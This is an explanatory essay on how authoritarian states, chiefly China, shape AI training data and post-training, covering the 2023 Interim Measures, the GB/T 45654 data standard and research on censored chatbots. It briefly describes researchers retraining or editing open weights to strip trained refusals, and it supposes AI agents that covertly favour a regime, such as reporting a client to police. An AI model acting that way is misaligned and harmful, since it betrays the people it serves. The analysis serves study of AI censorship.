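# Would authoritarian governments restrict AI training data and alignment to protect their own rule?

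## How a language model is made, and where a state can intervene

Political control of AI models is the use of state power to decide what the models learn and what they tell people. Governments that hold on to power partly by controlling newspapers, broadcasters and the internet have a reason to control chatbots too, since many people now use them to look things up. Their motive is regime interest, the interest of those in power in keeping it, which may differ from the public interest. Such a government can intervene in the data a model learns from, or in the behaviour the developer then trains it to produce. China supplies most of the evidence because it has written rules for chatbots and its companies publish models that outsiders can examine.

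A large language model is a program that continues text. The information it gives a user comes from the documents its developer collected, from later training, or from whatever the user or a search tool supplies during the conversation. The killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 can illustrate where a government could intervene. Chinese troops killed them on 3 and 4 June in the streets around Tiananmen Square, and the Communist Party has kept the subject out of the domestic media ever since.

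### Collecting text and pre-training

Developers start with a huge number of documents, mostly from the web. Before training, they clean and standardise this text, delete duplicates and filter out material they consider harmful (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *Position*, a paper on how safety techniques can double as censorship tools, Ball and Hackemann (2026) distinguish list-based filters from trained classifiers. A list-based filter drops every page from a blocked website, or every page with certain words. A classifier is a second model that scores each document, so it can detect a viewpoint as well as a name. A simple word list meant to remove accounts of the June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would also remove tourist guides to the square, and it would miss any account that avoided the obvious terms.

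The next stage is pre-training, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or "weights", to minimize the average error over the whole collection. A document that a filter has removed contributes nothing to that average. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as a lossy, biased compression of the training text and adds that the weights then stay fixed, so the model does not keep learning from its conversations. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), pre-training is the key stage at which models develop their core knowledge.

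A government could order developers to avoid certain sources, delete material on certain subjects, or train on a collection it has approved. Chinese authorities have moved in this direction. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that in 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and that the Party newspaper *People's Daily* has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training.

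This is the most expensive place to intervene, because it requires access to the whole training operation and the computing budget to train a model from scratch. The *Singapore Consensus* describes experiments with pre-training data as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. But the censorship is more thorough. According to Ball and Hackemann, a model cannot produce information absent from pre-training unless later training or the conversation supplies it. The second exception is important for a chatbot that can search the web, since one retrieved page would give it the missing information about the killings. A censor who had cleaned the training data would still have to control the search results.

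Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders must infer what was in it mostly from the model's answers. If a model never mentions the Tiananmen killings, however it is asked, the developer may have deleted them from the data, the data may have contained few mentions of them, or later training may have thoroughly suppressed what the model learned. Mentions may be rare because the web itself is censored, even if no developer was ordered to remove anything. A correct answer is much more informative, even if it appears only occasionally, because it shows that the fact survived in the model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) reports such answers from open-weight Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. The models often refused, deflected or made false statements about subjects such as Tiananmen,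 but sometimes answered correctly.

### Post-training

After pre-training, a model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers improve it through post-training. They first train it on questions paired with good answers. People then compare alternative answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some developers replace much of the human rating with written guidelines, which a model uses to criticise and revise its own drafts. Whoever chooses the examples, the raters or the guidelines sets the alignment target, meaning the behaviour and values that the training aims to produce. Ball and Hackemann's central point is that nothing in these methods guarantees a benign target.

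At this stage, a developer could pair questions about June 1989 with refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, distinguishes "hard" censorship, a flat refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive or deflecting reply. The developer could instead pair the questions with the official account, so that the model fluently explains that the authorities were right to end a political disturbance. The official account is probably more effective, because a user who gets a refusal can at least tell that something is missing.

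A government could dictate what a model refuses to answer, prescribe its answers, write the instructions for the raters, or require it to pass a test before release, as China does using question banks. The resulting changes are moderately expensive to make and persist wherever the model runs, though others can remove them with further training. Lin stresses that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the model had already absorbed the norms and omissions of its data during pre-training.

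Open weights make this kind of control fairly easy to find. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled more than 10,000 prompts that trigger censorship in R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that the censorship carries over, imperfectly, to models trained on R1's output. A filter in DeepSeek's app could not by itself explain that. Researchers can also compare the internal activity of different models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this and found a feature linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3, a model from Alibaba.

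### Filters and release

The public rarely uses the finished model on its own. The company adds a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precedes every conversation, and usually an output filter, separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks some of them. Neither changes the model itself, and both are quick and easy to alter. This suits a censor dealing with news, because a company can block the name of a protest that began this morning long before it could retrain the model.

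A filter can remove a model's answer about the killings after the user has started reading it. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, report that a DeepSeek chatbot has done this on sensitive questions, replacing the answer seconds later with "Let's talk about something else." The disappearance is evidence of the filter, and so is a difference between two copies of the same model. Batke and Edelson note that a Chinese chatbot gives more censored answers on a server in China than abroad, where the filter is absent.

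Such comparisons depend on how the company releases the model. If it offers only a service, the weights stay on its own machines and outsiders see only the final answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, names the training data, later training and filtering as possible origins of the model's constraints, and Lin considers the boundary between trained behaviour and external filtering in a closed system "empirically opaque". If the company publishes the weights, the release doesn't include its filter, and anyone can retrain the model. Independent groups have modified R1, some by training it on factual answers to questions it used to refuse, others by editing the weights most associated with censorship. A government interested only in control would presumably forbid open release, but China has so far let its leading developers keep publishing their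 weights.

### Delegated censorship

Companies, not Chinese officials, build these filters and write the training examples, and companies also did most of the censoring of the older internet. For *Delegated Censorship*, Sun and Zhao (2022) ran their own online political publication, tested different versions of its articles to see what the censors caught, and interviewed officials. They found that the state hands much of the responsibility to private internet companies and varies its scrutiny with the timing, the target and the stage of publication. In their account, this protects the regime's stability and legitimacy while keeping costs down, and it leaves room for some toleration.

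Delegating censorship to companies works because the government can hold them liable for illegal content, whether or not they knew it was illegal, without giving them a full list of what is banned. Authorities do send instructions about particular cases, but Batke and Edelson report that companies mostly have to compile their own lists of banned words, and that these lists differ from firm to firm. A firm that is unsure what is banned has good reason to block more than the law requires. An official list would weaken this incentive, since a firm could defend itself by pointing out that an item was not on it. Publicly listing the Tiananmen massacre would also mean mentioning it.

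Batke and Edelson cite research by the social scientist Blake Miller, who examined internal logs from the social network Weibo and concluded that platforms sometimes disobey censorship directives when obeying would mean losing engaging content. To check compliance, the internet regulator hired a research institute in 2020 to build a system that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and test how they responded.

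A Chinese model's refusal may reflect an explicit government order, but it may equally reflect the company's guess about what would get it into trouble, which varies between companies.

The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's dominant internet authority since 2014. According to Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace*, it writes and enforces the rules on online content and also oversees cybersecurity, data security and privacy. Companies that break the rules risk fines, removal from app stores and suspension. An encyclopaedia entry, *Cyberspace Administration of China*, places the agency under a commission of the Communist Party and lists its director, Zhuang Rongwen, as also a deputy head of the Party's Publicity Department, which is responsible for propaganda.

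### The Interim Measures of 2023

China's first binding regulation on generative AI extended this system to chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (Library of Congress, 2023) lists six other signatories: the National Development and Reform Commission, the National Radio and Television Administration, and the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), writing when the measures were still a draft, describes information control as a central goal of these rules and of two earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. It also points to provisions unrelated to censorship, such as a bar on excessive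 price discrimination.

The main political requirements are in Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). In AGORA's English text, those who provide or use such services must "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Party's official set of twelve values, which include prosperity, harmony and patriotism. The article also prohibits content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same sentence covers terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, so it combines protection of the regime with ordinary protection of the public.

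Other articles apply to earlier stages of production. Article 7 covers training data, and Article 8 requires developers who use human annotators to give them rules that conform to the Measures. Article 19 requires providers to explain their data and annotation rules to inspectors, which gives the state information about the process that outside researchers lack.

Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm before release, a procedure generally called filing. Eleven companies had reportedly completed it by 4 September 2023. By 2026 filing was routine. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded 48 new services for January and February, and the tracker's May notice recorded another 72 for March and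 April. Enforcement has also grown. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first phase of a clean-up campaign dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products.

The regulator published a much stricter draft of the rules on 11 April 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023), and relaxed many of its requirements in the final text.

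| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Before any service to the public | Only for services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
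| Training data | Provider answers for the legality of sources and must be able to ensure veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Lawful sources, and "effective measures" to improve the same qualities |
| Illegal output | Filtering, and retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction by retraining or similar steps, and a report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
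| Users' identity | Real-name registration | No such clause |
| Penalties | Suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws are silent | Suspension where other laws are silent; no fine |

In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng interpret several of these changes as a shift from requiring developers to achieve an outcome to requiring them to take measures toward it. A developer can show that it took such measures even though it could not guarantee the truth of billions of web documents. Sun and Zeng attribute much of the revision to comments from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime and from state-affiliated research institutes. MERICS, a Berlin research institute, adds in its commentary *China's censors back down on generative AI* that American export controls had already reduced the supply of advanced chips,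 and that the regulator's security-first approach conflicted with the government's ambition to catch up in AI.

The draft also required content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values", and the final version kept those values as a requirement. It dropped a ban on content that might upset the economic or social order, but added national security, the nation's image and social stability to the list of things content must not harm. The regulator relaxed its demand for truth but not for political conformity, which is some evidence that conformity mattered more to it. However, it may also have relaxed the demand for truth because nobody could have met it.

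The largest concession was Article 2, which exempts from the Measures companies, universities and other institutions that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun judged that this greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023, *平衡与发展*). As the Measures are written, a laboratory may train a model that describes June 1989 accurately and let its own staff use it. The Measures begin to apply when the laboratory opens the service to the public. They define a provider by the services it offers, including access through a programming interface, and no article mentions publishing a model's weights.

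## The argument that regimes will bend AI to their own interests

The Interim Measures regulate public services and do not restrict how laboratories train other models. A government could regulate only the finished product, but political scientists who study censorship have given reasons to expect rulers to care about training data too. Yang and Roberts (2023) argued in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda make the text of authoritarian countries more uniform, and that AI developed in democracies learns from that text. Autocracies can also use text from freer countries to train AI for repression.

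The idea grew out of the two researchers' 2021 study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*. It described how China's blocking of Chinese-language Wikipedia had strengthened Baidu Baike, a domestic substitute that is subject to censorship and makes its editors register their real names. Developers increasingly trained software on Baidu Baike, perhaps because it was much larger. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, reported that it had more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia.

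No official had to tell those developers anything. This is indirect influence, which works through the text that a controlled media system leaves on the web, and Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, have since tested it. The claim that rulers will also give developers orders about data and behaviour draws on the same research but needs more premises:

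1. Authoritarian rulers stay in power partly by controlling what people can find out and say to one another.
2. Chatbots give people information or help that weakens this control.
3. The rulers have power over the companies that build the chatbots their people use.
4. Filters around a finished model do not control its answers well enough.
5. The rulers value this control more than whatever AI progress it costs them.

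The conclusion of the argument is that authoritarian governments will extend their control to the data AI models learn from and the values the models are aligned to. The premises may be true in some countries but not in others.

### Information and staying in power

An autocrat faces threats from rivals in the elite and from the public. In the research review *Information Control in Autocracies*, Talgatova (2026) argues that managing either threat depends on controlling information, including what reaches the ruler.

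The threat a regime faces from the public depends mostly on whether people can coordinate. People who hate the government will still stay at home if they expect to be the only protesters, and under repression they hide their opinions, so nobody knows how many others would come. Public evidence of shared discontent changes that expectation for everyone at once. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could spur collective action, as this theory predicts.

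The best objection also comes from this research. If rulers mainly fear coordination, they can leave most political speech alone. They also have good reason to, because the central government can learn things from complaints about corrupt local officials that it might not learn otherwise. But selective censorship is still a form of control, and later studies have found that it covers more than calls to mobilise. Talgatova cites work by Li Shao showing that Chinese censors tolerate some complaints about the government's performance more readily than challenges to the Party's political primacy.

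The premise therefore holds, but more narrowly than people often state it. A ruler following this logic would want a chatbot that discusses bad hospitals fairly freely but declines to help plan a march. Companies already have reason to block more than the law requires. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, add that developers do not share the state's interest in learning from criticism, so a model that refuses mild criticism may be stricter than the rulers need.

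### Chatbots as a leak

A model trained on text from around the world contains facts that a national firewall keeps out. Yang gives this as China's reason for banning ChatGPT, which could have given users a way around the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Domestic models pose a smaller version of the same problem. Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, notes that Chinese companies also use foreign sources such as Wikipedia to stay competitive. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security included a threat to the security of the political regime among six principal risks from AI.

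However, a chatbot answers one person at a time. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) suggests this may help explain why Beijing eased its rules somewhat, since a model that tells one user something forbidden about Tiananmen threatens the Party less than a viral post does. The coordination theory itself supports this objection. If the danger lies in people learning what everyone else thinks, a private answer creates very little of it.

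The argument that regimes will bend AI to their own interests is weaker when applied to chatbots as helpers. Liu and colleagues observe that a social network decides whether a user's post may circulate, whereas a model's developer decides what the model will help someone do, including ordinary work such as drafting, translating and organising. Roberts, interviewed by Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, wondered whether AI could do some of the work of China's civil society organisations, which have been largely suppressed over the past 15 to 20 years. A few people with AI agents might search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, a task that once took an organisation.

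Private answers could also have a cumulative effect. Roberts compares today's few leading models to the handful of television channels before cable, because most people go to the same places for answers. The users who matter most to a censor are probably those who don't know that a subject is sensitive. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, argue that politically informed users often ask sensitive questions just to test the system, while less aware users want background information and don't get it. The premise is therefore plausible, though it depends more on practical help and gradual learning than on exposure to a single forbidden fact.

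### Power over developers

China's leaders have shown they will accept large losses to discipline the technology industry. According to the Carnegie Endowment, between 2020 and 2022 they halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the for-profit tutoring business. DeepSeek now gets closer attention than most firms. Provincial authorities reportedly screen investors who want to meet its leaders, and some employees have reportedly handed over their passports.

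Even so, a government can punish a company and still not get everything it wants from it. The companies and scholars who objected to the draft rules of April 2023 won a lighter compliance burden, but not permission to offer the public a politically uncensored chatbot.

Open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. Pan, interviewed alongside Roberts, thinks they give people more power to use AI for their own purposes. The Chinese government's power over DeepSeek doesn't extend to everyone who has downloaded R1. But most people will use the official app, so censors can still achieve most of what they want by controlling what it shows.

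Governments without a leading developer of their own are in a weaker position because they depend on foreign companies, which could withdraw, or on foreign governments, which could restrict exports. They can still block a service or require censorship as a condition of entering their market. Ball and Hackemann recall that Google once agreed to censor its search results to gain access to China, and they worry that a developer might apply the strictest country's rules to all its users to avoid the cost of separate versions.

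### Why filters might not be enough

A ruler who could get what they wanted from filters would have little reason to interfere with training, and some evidence suggests that filters do much of the censoring. Woo reports that when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers, much of the censorship vanished. Roberts's own research on censorship also supports the objection. Roberts has argued that censorship often works through friction, by making information tedious to get, which deters most people even though determined users get through. If so, a filter that some users can evade may be enough. Ball and Hackemann also acknowledge, in discussing objections to their paper, that a government can ban a model.

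Bans work against foreign models, but a country that wants its own AI industry has to let its people use domestic ones. Filters for chatbots are also harder to build than filters for social media. Liu and colleagues point out that a platform checks a fixed body of posts, while restrictions on a model have to handle every new prompt, however it is phrased. A filter that tries to catch them all becomes clumsy. Pan was using DeepSeek to find ticket prices and opening times for a relative's visit to the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall when the whole conversation disappeared, apparently because it had touched on Mao Zedong. A company that loses customers this way has a commercial reason to train its model to avoid the subject gracefully.

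China's regulators evidently don't think filters are enough. According to Woo, rules formalised in November 2025 provide for screening training data for politically sensitive content and for an ideological test before a chatbot is released to the public.

Still, these replies are a stronger argument for controlling post-training, which is cheaper, than for controlling pre-training data. Cleaning the data makes most sense when a government expects outsiders to retrain the model. Outsiders can remove a trained refusal fairly easily, but they would have to supply any facts the model had never learned.

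### The price of control

Rulers also want AI for economic growth and military strength, and they may worry that strict control will slow its development. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in Chinese policy in which leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they feel technologically behind, then reassert ideological control when they feel strong. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, during an economic slump, led them to loosen control. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence over AI at the expense of the internet regulator. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan expressed the prevailing view in a title, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." After DeepSeek's success in 2025, the two conditions that usually guide policy conflicted, because renewed technological confidence favored tighter control while the still-weak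 economy favored looser control.

Press reports suggest that officials still disagree about how far to restrict AI, but there is little evidence of an open dispute. Woo cites people "familiar with the government's thinking" who said that the authorities don't want to regulate so much that China falls behind the United States. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025), a short item based on the *Journal*'s reporting, recast this as a debate, with hesitation among "some officials". Neither report names an official or describes two camps. The rivalry between the planning agency and the internet regulator is better documented, but it concerns how heavy the rules should be, and nobody in these accounts proposes lifting the limits on what chatbots can say about the Party.

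Repression also hurts the censors themselves. Eddie Yang uses "authoritarian data problem" in another sense, to mean that repression deprives the state's own AI of useful data. People who are afraid don't write subversive posts, so a censorship model has few examples to learn from. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more repression, and that its accuracy drops further in a crisis, when people reveal what they think.

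The usual reply is that rulers can have both political control and capable AI. Most of what makes AI valuable has nothing to do with politics, and both Pan and Roberts consider Chinese models very good at ordinary tasks. In September 2026, Beijing warned of political dangers and rejected American calls to slow development, which suggests that it also believes it can have both. The reply would fail if political training damaged a model's general abilities.

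The premises are specific enough for evidence to count against them:

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Rulers depend on controlling information | Authoritarian governments let political news and organising circulate freely for years and prove just as secure |
| Chatbots weaken that control | People with access to uncensored models learn little new about politics and don't use them to organise, or rulers stop blocking foreign chatbots |
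| Rulers have power over developers | Leading domestic companies openly offer the public uncensored models and go unpunished |
| Filters are not enough | Regulators approve services whose underlying models answer freely, so long as the filter catches the answers, and drop their rules on training |
| Rulers value control above the progress it costs | A government that falls behind in AI relaxes its political demands, and not just its paperwork |

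### What counts as regime interest

All governments restrict some speech, so the argument is only interesting if it concerns restrictions meant to keep the rulers in power. One way to judge a restriction is to ask whether a successor government with no stake in its predecessor's survival would have reason to keep it. Many restrictions will serve both the rulers and some other purpose.

The Tiananmen killings are the easiest case, because a successor government would have no reason to hide them and might well publicise them. Taiwan is harder. A democratic Chinese government could also claim the island, and many of its citizens might agree, so a model that states the claim is not necessarily serving the Party. Suppressing the opposing arguments is different, because it protects the official position from challenge. Pan and Xu similarly distinguish events that the Chinese government suppresses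 altogether, such as protests, from topics where it censors particular viewpoints, such as Taiwan and ethnic minorities.

Almost any government would keep a ban on ethnic hatred. But officials can apply the accompanying bans on separatism and on harming national unity to a factual account of how the state treats a minority. One way to test whether the rules protect minorities or the regime is to see whether the regulator objects to answers that insult Uyghurs or to answers that report their detention.

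Rules against disaster rumours can likewise protect both the public and the government. A false report that a dam has burst can cause a deadly panic, and any government would want a chatbot not to spread it. But officials also label true but embarrassing reports as rumours. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A rule that covers everything the authorities have not yet confirmed, rather than only false claims, also protects them from blame.

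Pornography seems to have little to do with holding power, and governments of every kind restrict it. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) reports that Tony Yang (a different scholar from Eddie Yang) has argued that wide censorship of non-political material makes repression seem normal. If so, a ban on pornography could help a regime even if that isn't the ban's purpose. It can also help because the same system can block both pornography and political material. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 campaign in which companies improved their software for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Purpose is still a better criterion than effect, because almost any successful policy, including providing clean water, helps a government stay in power.

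Rules about self-harm serve the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Woo that political content has always been the Party's top priority, but that some people in the system care deeply about AI's other social effects, especially on children. Researchers outside China told Woo that Chinese chatbots were less likely than American ones to steer people towards self-harm. Counting every refusal by a Chinese model would therefore overstate political control.

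Liu and colleagues offer a way to separate the two. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only three features: whether the request involved mobilising people, whether it supported or opposed the government, and whether it concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. To move a request from one country to another, they changed only the city names and the word for the government, replacing Beijing and Shanghai with Washington and Atlanta, for example. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. Neither general caution about politics nor a shared moral objection to protest can explain that difference. Mobilisation also raised refusals more than opposition did, even when people wanted to rally in support of the government. That result is easier to explain by a fear of crowds than by models simply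 reflecting patriotic values. The experiment does not show whether regulation, training data or company caution produced the pattern.

### Four versions of the conclusion

People who say that regimes will bend AI to their interests may mean any of these:

1. Models will refuse to discuss certain topics.
2. Models will assert the official account as true.
3. Models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision, will favour the regime in what they do.
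4. Models will obey the rulers in everything.

The premises give most reason to expect refusals, since a refusal is enough to keep a model from leaking information. They also give some reason to expect the official account, which hides the gap that a refusal reveals. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found both the motive and the behaviour plausible enough to test. Its researchers asked three Chinese chatbots the same questions in simplified Chinese, and the chatbots repeated authorised rhetoric word for word when asked about the legitimacy of one-party rule. But not every false answer is an official one. Pan and Xu got a reply that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. No propaganda department would have written that, so the model may have known almost nothing about Liu and made something up.

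The claim that AI agents will act in the regime's favour goes much further. An agent that screens job applicants might mark down anyone who had signed a petition, or one that reviews contracts might report a client to the police. A list of forbidden questions does not train a model to do this, and a developer could fully satisfy the censors with a model that takes no political action. Refusing to help organise a rally comes closest, since it withholds practical assistance, but the user still knows that they were not helped. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, found substantial authoritarian tendencies in models from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China, and the country of origin did not predict them. An authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened these tendencies in 15 of 17 models. This suggests that who operates an agent can matter more than where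 its developer is based.

The claim that rulers would want a totally obedient AI needs a different argument, because such an AI would appeal to them mainly for reasons other than controlling what the public reads. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives one in an essay that Truex quotes. He argues that autocracies depend on people to carry out their orders, that people sometimes refuse, and that AI would remove that limit. This motive is easy to believe, at least for future systems. But the ruler would have to trust the company that trained the model. A chatbot's refusal to discuss Tiananmen is no evidence that its developer could make it obey the Politburo, or would want to.

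## What China's rules require of training data

Article 7 of the Interim Measures, on training data, doesn't specify which websites developers should avoid or how much cleaning is enough. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) gives them figures to work with. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The drafters included companies that have to follow the standard, among them Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

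The standard applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public, mainly those whose services must go through filing. It also contains tests of models' answers and rules for the people who label examples. It defines training data as everything used directly as input for training, so the data clauses cover post-training as well as pre-training.

### Choosing and cleaning sources

A developer has to check every source twice. Before collecting from a source, it takes a random sample and measures how much of it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which here covers 29 kinds of content. If the share is above 5 percent, the developer may not collect from that source. After collection, it samples the data it obtained and may not train on a source that exceeds the same limit. The developer can check the samples manually, with keyword searches or with classifiers.

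A source can be a domain name, a data supplier or an open dataset, and which one the developer tests can change the result. A developer that crawls a dissident news site directly would test that site on its own and probably reject it. If it gets the same pages from an open dataset drawn from millions of sites, it can treat the whole dataset as the source, and the forbidden share may be well under 5 percent.

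In that case, the developer can remove the pages only in the next step, when it must filter illegal and unhealthy information out of all its training data before use. It must again use keywords, classifiers or manual checks. The standard doesn't specify whether to delete a whole document or just the offending passage.

Suppose a website has a million pages and 6 percent of them contain forbidden content. The developer must drop the whole site, including 940,000 acceptable pages. If the share were 4 percent, the developer could keep the site, filter out the 40,000 forbidden pages and train on the other 960,000.

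The developer knows only the share of forbidden pages in its sample, and the standard sets no sample size for this check. With a sample of 200 pages, the developer rejects a site if it finds 11 or more forbidden pages. The standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true share and *n* the sample size. Near the 5 percent limit, this is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between either site's share and the limit.

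| True share of forbidden pages | Expected number in a sample of 200 | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 8 | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| 6 percent | 12 | 34 percent | 12 percent |

The second check catches most of the bad sites that passed the first, but it also raises the chance of wrongly rejecting the acceptable site from 18 to 33 percent. A sample of 4,000 would classify either site correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

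A larger sample would not correct a classifier's errors. If a classifier flags every forbidden page but also 2 percent of the harmless ones, the measured share of forbidden pages will be 5.9 percent for the site whose true share is 4 percent, and the developer will drop the site. A keyword list that flags tourist guides to Tiananmen Square makes this kind of error. Such errors are likely to be more common on sites that discuss Chinese politics or history than on cooking sites.

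The 5 percent rule probably removes specialised sources most reliably, such as those on pornography or on human rights in China. A large foreign newspaper might pass because it publishes so much about sport and business, and the filter would then have to catch its reports on Chinese politics.

### Foreign data and records

The standard requires several sources for each language and each type of data, such as text or images. A developer that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard gives no ratio, and a company that uses only domestic data also complies. The Chinese term for "foreign" means outside the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, where many uncensored Chinese-language texts come from.

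This rule could serve ordinary purposes, since a Chinese assistant needs data on Chinese law, schools and food. But domestic text has already passed through censorship, so adding more of it also gives the official account more weight. The rule sets no ratio, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

The record-keeping duties depend on how the developer got the data:

- For an open dataset, it must comply with the licence or obtain authorisation.
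- For data it collected itself, it must keep collection records, and it may not take pages whose owners forbid crawling or personal information that people have refused to share.
- For purchased data, it needs a contract and must review the supplier's commitments on source, quality and safety.
- For users' conversations, it should have records of their authorisation.

These duties benefit copyright holders and users. An assessor using the standard's suggested method would check at least 1,000 items of self-collected data for details such as the time and source of collection. A censor could see from the same records which foreign sites the developer had used.

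### The list of forbidden content

Appendix A of the standard lists 31 "safety risks" in five groups. The first four groups contain the 29 that count as illegal and unhealthy information, and the other two apply only to specialised services. The table sorts the risks by whether restricting them mainly protects the regime or would be familiar in most countries.

| Group | Items | Political or ordinary |
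|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system | Political |
| | Endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image | Political, although every state protects its security |
| | Inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | Political |
| | Terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography | Ordinary |
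| | False and harmful information; other content prohibited by law | Could be either |
| Discrimination (9) | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | Ordinary |
| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | Ordinary |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | Ordinary |
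| Failures in specialised services (2) | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful content in fields such as medicine and finance | Ordinary |

Most of the 31 items are ordinary harms, and only three are plainly political. But those three are very broad. A cautious company could easily conclude that a sober history of June 1989 harms the national image or undermines social stability, even though it doesn't incite anyone to overthrow the government. The list names no event, person or organisation, which leaves that judgement to the company.

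The names go into a keyword library that each developer has to build. Appendix B, which describes how to assess compliance, calls for at least 10,000 keywords and weekly updates. The library must cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, with at least 200 keywords for each item under socialist core values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500 keywords, of which only 600 are for the three political items. The developer decides how to distribute the other 7,500 of the 10,000.

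In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the May 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise concluded from this emphasis on the first two groups that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". The numbers alone don't support so strong a conclusion, because the group with the most keywords also includes terrorism and pornography. The weekly updates suggest a political purpose more strongly. Slang for pornography changes too, but a list needs new entries every week mainly if it has to keep up with the news.

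After filtering, the developer tests the remaining data. For each type of data, people examine at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software examines at least 10 percent of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

A collection of a billion documents could therefore pass with about 20 million forbidden ones still in it. The tests also count every violation equally, so an obscene joke lowers the score as much as an account of the Tiananmen killings. A developer that removed pornography thoroughly could leave a fair amount of political material and still pass. It would not have fully met its duty to remove that material, but the assessment would probably not detect the failure.

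### How the text changed

TC260, the cybersecurity committee responsible for the standard, published a first version in October 2023, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). It finalized the document in February 2024 as TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260-003 was technical guidance, which ranks below a national standard, and it became the basis for GB/T 45654.

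| Subject | October 2023 draft | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source above 5 percent | Developer adds it to a blacklist | Developer rejects it, with checks before and after collection | Same, with random samples |
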